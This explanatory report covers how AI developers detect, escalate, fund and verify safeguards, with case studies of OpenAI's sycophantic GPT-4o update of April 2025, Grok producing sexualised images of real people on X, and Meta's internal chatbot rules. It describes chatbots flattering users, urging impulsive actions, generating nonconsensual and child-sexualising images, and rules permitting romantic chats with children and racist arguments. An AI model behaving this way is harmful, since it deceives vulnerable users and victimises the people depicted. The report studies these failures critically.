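# Organisational risk management at AI developers: monitoring deployed systems and applying safeguards

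## From a published safety commitment to a working safeguard

Organisational risk management at an AI developer means finding out what harm the company's systems do or might do, deciding how to respond, and checking that the response happened. It concerns who looks for problems, who hears about them, who has the power to delay a product, and whose budget covers the work. Much of the public discussion of AI safety is instead about technique, such as how to train a model to refuse a dangerous request.

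A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for computer viruses, a limit on which customers may use a model, and a decision to pause a launch. *Monitoring* means collecting and examining what a system and its users do, to find harm or signs of it. It is also a safeguard, but it prevents very little harm until someone acts on the results.

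*External deployment* means making a model available to customers or the public. *Internal deployment* means using it inside the company that built it, for purposes such as research or writing code. Internal use often comes first and often involves the stronger model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A safeguard that engineers switch on at launch doesn't cover this earlier internal use.

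### What a safety framework contains

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply in response. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. By December 2025 there were twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and four smaller developers.

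Most frameworks rest on a company's promise to strengthen safeguards before going further if a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that calls for them. OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then promises safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release.

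METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the twelve documents into nine elements and counts how many companies include each.

| Element | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
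| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

METR counted stated intentions to set up oversight, so the perfect score for accountability does not show that oversight offices exist or have staff. The comparison is also becoming dated. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, now lists version 3.4.

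It is hard to say whether the frameworks work. Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether companies comply, partly because the frameworks are new and have no standard audit. They also cite a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments and neglected others.

### The seven steps

Several people have to do routine work to turn a commitment in a safety framework into a working filter. This section splits that work into seven steps and follows one ordinary, invented case through them. Suppose a company sells a chatbot, and fraudsters discover that it will write convincing scam messages in a bank's name if they ask for "training material for new bank staff".

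1. **Detect.** An automated monitor picks up a cluster of near-identical requests for bank training texts.
2. **Triage.** An analyst reads a sample, sets aside the real bank trainers, estimates how many accounts are running the scam, and ranks the problem against the day's other alerts.
3. **Escalate.** The analyst can close accounts but cannot change the product, so the finding has to go to someone who can. Escalation means passing a finding to a person with the authority to act on it.
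4. **Decide.** A product manager chooses between a new filter, retraining the model, closing accounts one by one, and leaving things alone. The filter will block some honest trainers as well, and someone has to accept that.
5. **Fund.** The filter needs two engineers for three weeks, plus computing power for every message it reads from then on. Another team's feature slips.
6. **Implement.** The engineers build the filter, test it on old conversations and switch it on everywhere the model runs, including the version that business customers reach through their own software.
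7. **Verify.** Someone other than those engineers tries the scam again in new wordings and other languages, and looks a month later at whether the messages have stopped or the fraudsters have found another excuse.

Real cases do not always follow these steps in order. In an emergency, a company may pull a feature within the hour and argue about the cost later. But a safeguard that fails at any one step does not protect the person who receives the scam message, and people outside the company cannot tell which step failed.

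METR's nine elements cover some parts of this chain better than others, and none is about budget or staff. Tests and their timetable fall under detection, thresholds and halting conditions fall under the decision, and accountability falls under verification. A few companies also say who decides. Bengio and colleagues report that NVIDIA requires a business unit leader's approval for models at its second-highest risk score and an independent committee's approval at the highest.

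### The three lines model

Other industries have an established way to divide responsibility for risk, called the *three lines model*. Operating teams manage risk, a risk function oversees them, and internal audit checks both for the board. The model probably dates from around 2000, and banks and their regulators adopted it in earnest after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill each line at an AI developer.

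The first line is the people who build and sell the product. At a research laboratory, these are the project leads and, above them, an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. In the scam case, they choose, fund and build the filter. The second line is a risk management team under a chief risk officer, along with lawyers and compliance staff who advise but do not decide. They provide expertise the first line lacks and are also supposed to challenge it, for instance by asking why the filter does not cover business customers. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains, reports directly to the board. Its staff would examine whether the company's way of handling misuse works at all.

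Some teams at AI developers, especially technical safety researchers, do not fit neatly into this scheme. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving such teams second-line duties, since they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), however, puts the technical safety and security teams in the second line, along with the lawyers. Schuett's caution seems right where the safety team builds the filters itself, because it would then be overseeing its own work.

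Schuett collects the many criticisms of the model. First-line managers have historically had more to gain from profit than from caution. Second-line staff may be too close to these managers, know less than they do, and see only what the managers choose to show them. The risk scholars Davies and Zhivitskaya write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", so extra layers can breed complacency as well as cost money.

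Schuett found no good study, in any industry, of whether the full model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perception. The case for using the model at AI developers therefore rests mostly on the plausible argument that when nobody has written down who is responsible for a risk, two teams can each assume that the other is handling it. Schuett saw no sign of the model at the leading laboratories in 2022, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no central risk function at any of twelve companies.

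### Who gains from a safeguard, and who pays

A clear division of duties still leaves the question of why a company would spend the money. A short calculation shows the difficulty. Let *p* be the yearly chance of some harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that risk a safeguard removes, and *c* what the safeguard costs per year. The expected loss it avoids is *p* × *r* × *L*, and society as a whole gains if

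*prL* > *c*.

The company, however, bears only a share *s* of the loss. The rest falls on customers, bystanders or the public. On its own accounts the company gains only if

*sprL* > *c*.

Suppose a harm has a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a $20 million safeguard would halve that risk. The expected loss avoided is 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year, so society comes out $30 million ahead. If the company bears 20% of the loss, it would pay $20 million to save an expected $10 million, and a finance department looking only at those figures would turn the safeguard down.

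With everything else fixed, the safeguard would pay for itself from the company's point of view only if the company bore at least 40% of the loss. If the company's share stays at 20% and the probability varies instead, the safeguard is worthwhile for society once the yearly chance of harm passes 0.4%, but for the company only above 2%. Nobody can reliably tell 0.4% from 2% for a kind of disaster that has never happened, so a manager keen to launch and a colleague keen to wait can both choose honest estimates and reach opposite conclusions.

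*s* is probably well below 100%. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, arrive late or are hard to trace. They give the example of fake intimate images, where the victim bears much of the cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes the same fraction in a formal model of companies that deploy AI and decide how much checking to do. In the model, companies that bear less than the full social cost of failures do less checking than a planner acting for everyone would choose. Checking by one company also produces tools and knowledge that its competitors can use, so even a careful company captures only part of the benefit.

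Real decisions differ from this arithmetic in several ways. The inputs are mostly unknown, *r* as much as *p*, since few safeguards have a long record of use. A scandal can drive away customers and staff, which raises the company's effective share of the loss. The people in charge may also sincerely not want to hurt anyone, and pay for the safeguard even if the calculation doesn't justify it. But competition can make a safeguard less attractive. If it delays a launch, *c* includes the sales lost to a less cautious rival, which could far exceed the $20 million for engineers and computers.

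Liability is the obvious way to raise *s*, because courts can make a company pay for losses it caused to others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that some legal scholars define negligence by a similar formula, under which a person is negligent if the probability of a foreseeable harm times the loss exceeds the expected benefit of running the risk. Others dispute that definition. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the developer liable directly increases safety spending but also reduces the profits that fund it, so the net effect depends on the nature of the costs.

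### Where nobody has settled how to do it

Even a company willing to pay has no agreed method for parts of the job. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through the stages of the standard risk management process and lists 39 unresolved problems for the most capable general-purpose models. In 8 of them the science is unsettled, in 12 people broadly agree on what to do but fail to do it, and in 19 AI fits badly with established risk management. The paper's stages come from international standards and do not line up exactly with the seven steps above. It does not treat monitoring and reporting as separate topics, but it touches on most of the steps.

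Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is the weakest step. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not how likely it is to harm anyone. Many also consider *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies choose different baselines. Some compare a new model with competitors' models, others with their own previous model or with what people can do unaided. If each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last one on the market, total risk can rise substantially without any single company exceeding its limit. For internal deployment, Ziosi and colleagues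 cite researchers who suspect that formal decision procedures may be largely absent.

Detection is difficult because developers and the businesses that build on their models hold different information and share it voluntarily, if at all. Triage is harder still when harm builds up slowly, because an analyst or filter that looks at one conversation at a time can miss the pattern. Ziosi and colleagues give the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, in which the model had mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats. Escalation depends on alerts that stay accurate, but users change their behaviour as models change, so an alert that used to work may now escalate the wrong cases.

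The standards do not treat funding as a separate stage. It comes up mainly as a question of how to give companies an incentive to monitor thoroughly when monitoring is largely voluntary. Engineers have many tools for implementation but little proof that they work reliably. One public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of models then in commercial use.

In many early audits that companies described as external, the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work and defined its scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results. Governments are not yet well placed to provide independent verification instead. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Ziosi and colleagues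 also cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any visible response or correction.

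## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then began withdrawing it four days later. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or helpful. The incident is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published two accounts of its mistake and more than 40 current and former employees later spoke to the New York Times. Detection more or less worked, since some testers noticed before launch that something was wrong, but OpenAI made the wrong decision about how to respond.

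The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. In the release note, quoted by BGR, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update. The most vocal users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

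OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second and longer account, that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company monitored feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday night, it edited the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

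### How thumbs-up ratings changed the model

OpenAI explained that it refines a model that can already write by scoring the model's answers to prompts and then training it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a weighted combination of several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

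In an invented example, someone asks a model about a weak business plan, and it can answer frankly or flatteringly. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs-up signal scores the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs-up signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Above a weight of 37.5%, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still prefers the frank answer as strongly as before. OpenAI gave no actual weights, but it described a similar effect, in which the update's changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

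OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not blame the thumbs-up signal alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated on the Monday reached a simpler conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If OpenAI's account is right, only a test of all the changes together could have caught the problem.

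According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' preferences between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Some employees had warned that overusing these preferences could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on them because the model was so successful with users, an effect on usage that one person who worked on it described as a "'wow' bump".

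### The evidence before launch

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The company later conceded that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

Poor results in the safety evaluations could block a launch. These evaluations focused mostly on malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health and, for some models, dangerous capabilities such as help with bioweapons. OpenAI measured hallucinations (invented facts) and deception too, but mainly to track progress. A flattering model could easily pass all these tests, because the people it flatters usually have no bad intentions and ask for nothing forbidden.

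After engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

The problems with HH showed up in spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language.

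The two sources differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team named the problem internally but the decision-makers received a vaguer warning, which would mean that the escalation step failed too.

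OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Waiting would have meant giving up a visible gain in usage because a few colleagues felt that something was wrong, which is hard to argue for in any company.

But the A/B test was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured users' approval, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the test. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but they had missed the problem, so the spot checks were the only launch evidence that pointed to it.

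OpenAI also had some reason to doubt that more use meant a better product. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This makes daily return visits a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for people, although it doesn't show that heavy use caused the trouble, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

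OpenAI's Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. But the launch process did not test whether a new version followed that rule. Researchers at OpenAI were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, and the company had begun work on a sycophancy test, but none of this work was yet part of launch decisions. Without a test, decision-makers had only people's opinions about whether a model was sycophantic. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

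### What the rollback left in place

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known to staff as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly criticised as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was live for less than a week, so it probably explains few of these cases, and the versions before and after it are more relevant. It is also hard to establish whether ChatGPT caused the crises. Some doctors think a chatbot that agrees with everything can worsen delusions, while OpenAI and others argue that it is unclear how many of these people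 would have become ill anyway.

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after protests. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to switch. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

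### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some releases in an "alpha" phase, and publish known limitations alongside incremental updates.

OpenAI reported results from the tests within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the new model, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the training scores and the test results, the improvement may look larger than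 it is.

OpenAI's later reporting on sycophancy is less detailed. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on the subject, though the company may still test for it privately. The card does include long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. On emotional reliance, 96.3% of the new model's responses complied with policy, compared with 99.5% for its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reviewed live experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses. This is better practice than in April 2025 because the company checked for bad answers as well as user satisfaction.

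OpenAI seems to have stopped keeping its promise to publish limitations. In its *Model Release Notes*, the June 2025 entries for a voice update and the o3-pro model list known limitations. Four entries on the everyday "Instant" models between February and May 2026 describe improvements in tone and style but list no limitations. The notes up to August 2026 also do not mention an alpha phase, although OpenAI had planned one only "in some cases".

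The promise to block launches is harder to check, because OpenAI's release notes cover only what it released. They do record a case of monitoring after launch. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags.

Testers probably did not gain much authority. In August 2025 OpenAI moved Model Behavior, the team of roughly 14 researchers that had objected to HH, into the larger group that refines its models, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The team now reported to the head of that group. This may bring its concerns into training earlier, but it makes the team less independent. The same argument came up when OpenAI moved its safety team into research in 2026. The Next Web reports that the company said safety staff would have a say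 from the start, and critics replied that they would lose independence as a check before launch.

The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI says it has adjusted training so that user feedback does not have too much influence, but it has not published a limit on how much weight that feedback can carry.

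### Counting users in distress

In spring 2025 OpenAI could not see how many troubling conversations were taking place. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. By October it had begun to measure them. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that in a given week:

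- 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania
- 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so the first figure comes to 1.2 million people a week (0.0015 × 800,000,000) and the second to 560,000. Adding the figures would count some people twice, because one person can show several signs. The figures also do not measure harm done by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been in distress without it.

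To make such estimates, OpenAI writes detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, then uses automated detection on a sample of real ones. This method is error-prone when the condition is rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users are in crisis, and a detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 18 people, almost double the true number, and about 10 of those 18 would not be in crisis.

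OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false positives to find more of the real cases, but it still misses some. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its filters had sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimated its severity. People can also hide their distress, or express it in ways the guides do not cover.

OpenAI separately estimated that its updated model gave these users 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines, depending on the type of conversation. But clinicians who judged whether individual responses were desirable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The company warned that its prevalence figures could change substantially as its methods improved, and outsiders cannot repeat the count without access to the conversations.

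## Grok's image editing and Meta's chatbot rules

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within four days. In two other consumer cases, xAI and Meta changed their safeguards only after outsiders had raised the problem. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X in December 2025 and January 2026. Meta's internal rules let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children until Reuters asked about the rules in August 2025.

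### Two weeks of images and restrictions

xAI also owns X, where Grok has a public account. Anyone can tag that account under someone else's post, and Grok answers in public. In December 2025 xAI merged its image editing tools into X, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. A stranger could now ask Grok to put a woman in a bikini, and the picture would appear underneath her own photo. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that tagged Grok. In 97.5% of the replies among them, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post.

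Demand for Grok's images jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

On 2 January the French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Grok's account posted that "lapses in safeguards" had been found and were being urgently fixed, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The chatbot itself wrote that post, so it is poor evidence that xAI was working on fixes. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted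 X on 5 January.

Three days later X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell significantly, though critics said the company was now charging for abuse. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The measures also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

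The new block had large gaps. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate swimwear pictures of real people the next morning. Grok's public account mostly stopped generating images of people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and its app and website still allowed sexual content in private. X also said it would block such images where they were illegal and that xAI would do the same in the app, but the Post found that American users of the app could still make them.

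After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with fully clothed photos of themselves or colleagues, and Reuters published the results on 3 February. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) recounts that Grok still made sexualised images in private, even after the reporters warned that the person pictured had not consented. X had put its strongest restrictions on Grok's public account, where journalists and regulators could most easily see the images.

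### Estimates of scale

Conger and colleagues published two estimates, their own and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit. Bouchaud measured an earlier period, part of which was quieter.

| Estimate | Images examined | How they sorted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | One AI model found women, another found sexual content; staff checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
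| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December–8 January | Counted sexual positions, underwear, swimwear and suggestive fluids | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or just over 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December–1 January | Google's Gemini model; a hand check of 100 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

The estimates differ partly because their definitions do. The CCDH's rules count a bikini picture as sexualised, and none of the three methods establishes whether the person had agreed to it. Copyleaks, an AI detection company, looked for nonconsensual images. Indicator reports that it found roughly one a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December. That rate equals about 1,400 a day, far below the other estimates, but Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and the figure covered only that stream.

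The best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is much less certain than the totals. The CCDH found 101 such images in its sample and scaled them up. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. Bouchaud checked by hand the images of people who looked 18 or younger and found 30 showing girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of Bouchaud's sample, compared with 0.5% of the CCDH's. Even the lower rate would mean thousands of images in the nine days after Musk's post.

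Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### What xAI's policies covered

xAI already had a rule against such images. In its Acceptable Use Policy of January 2025, xAI (2025) barred users from depicting people "in a pornographic manner" and from sexualising children. But this policy governs users. It lets the company suspend someone who asks for a forbidden picture, without promising that Grok will refuse to make it.

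xAI sets out its own duties in its safety framework, which it updated on 30 December 2025, a day before the surge. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control, with most of its detail on weapons, and does not mention sexual or intimate images. Under the framework, Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, but there is no such limit for requests to undress someone.

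In the framework, xAI (2025) also described monitoring public interactions with Grok on X and "rapidly responding" to the kinds of risk the framework covers. It presented this as an advantage, since people use most chatbots in private, where outsiders cannot report problems. Read strictly, the promise did not cover photographs edited to undress people, but anyone monitoring Grok's public replies for other risks would very likely have noticed them.

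xAI revised the framework in June 2026. xAI (2026) now lists reports from employees among the ways it may learn of an incident, and may reassess a model if integrating it into the company's systems materially increases risk. A rule like that could have prompted a review before the December merger with X, but the framework's four main risk areas still leave out intimate images. The explicit ban is again in the policy for users. SpaceXSI (2026), the name on that policy since Musk's SpaceX bought xAI, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" in the version of 14 August.

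### Warnings and xAI's safety staff

People inside both companies had noticed the problem months earlier. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked with Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about the practice drew more than 27 million views.

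Escalation was harder because X's safety staff struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior leaders handled other key safety duties, and three of them announced their departures in early December.

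X's existing filters offered little protection because they typically found child abuse images by matching uploads against a database of known illegal pictures, and a photo Grok had just altered would have no match there.

More staff would probably not have been enough. According to the same investigation, xAI had rolled back limits on sexual material, and Musk was promoting "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talk to Grok. As with ChatGPT's flattering update, use rose alongside the harmful behaviour. Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, although publicity about the images may account for some or all of the increase. The 8 January restriction also suggests that management could have limited the feature earlier if it had wanted to.

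This account relies heavily on former employees, some of them anonymous, and neither xAI nor X answered the Post's detailed questions. Another former employee, quoted in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026), said Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". After the scandal, xAI began recruiting safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abuse and child safety violations.

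Musk replied publicly that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes has unexpected results, and that the company then fixes the bug immediately. He also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", but critics were objecting to more than nudity, and much of the outcry concerned bikinis and sexual poses. Hacking also explains little of this output. Bouchaud documented users simply asking Grok to put a teenager in "a tiny black bikini", and it complied.

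X said it removes illegal content and suspends accounts. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. This holds the user responsible, although xAI's own system generates the images.

### The investigations of X

Britain's data protection regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*).

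Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), listed the case as still open in October, with no findings. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside its questions about children's access to harmful content to focus on whether X protects people from illegal content.

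The Commission is examining X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X has filed three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment.

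That investigation was still unresolved in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. xAI also faces lawsuits in the United States. Vergnolle cites accusations that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and lacked "industry-standard guardrails".

### The rules Meta approved

Meta's own rules allowed the behaviour. A 200-page internal document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, set out which answers were acceptable from the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Reuters obtained the document and described it in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025).

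Meta's rules for users who describe themselves as children allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, and one acceptable answer called a child's body "a work of art", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. The document said that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". It also allowed chatbots to invent information if they added a disclaimer, and to argue that Black people are "dumber than White people".

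Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved these standards, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. Under the three lines model, the lawyers who approved this behaviour are expected to challenge product teams.

This failure differs from xAI's. If a monitor at Meta had flagged a chatbot flirting with a 13-year-old, an analyst who checked the conversation against the standards could have closed the alert as acceptable. More analysts or a quicker route to management would not have changed that. At xAI, an analyst who checked a photograph edited to undress someone could have found a violation of the use policy, but would then have needed someone to act on it.

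Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. PC Gamer reports that a representative called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies prohibit content that sexualises children. Meta did not comment on the passage about race.

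The explanation is possible, since reviewers of a 200-page document may miss individual examples and a company can have two policies that contradict each other. But the permission was a stated rule in a section about children, which makes an oversight harder to believe. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office called the rule's inclusion "inexplicable" and urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

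Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from a company producing it itself. The distinction also applies to Grok's pictures, and it separates Meta's chatbot rules from the largest child safety case against the company, which concerns the design of its social networks.

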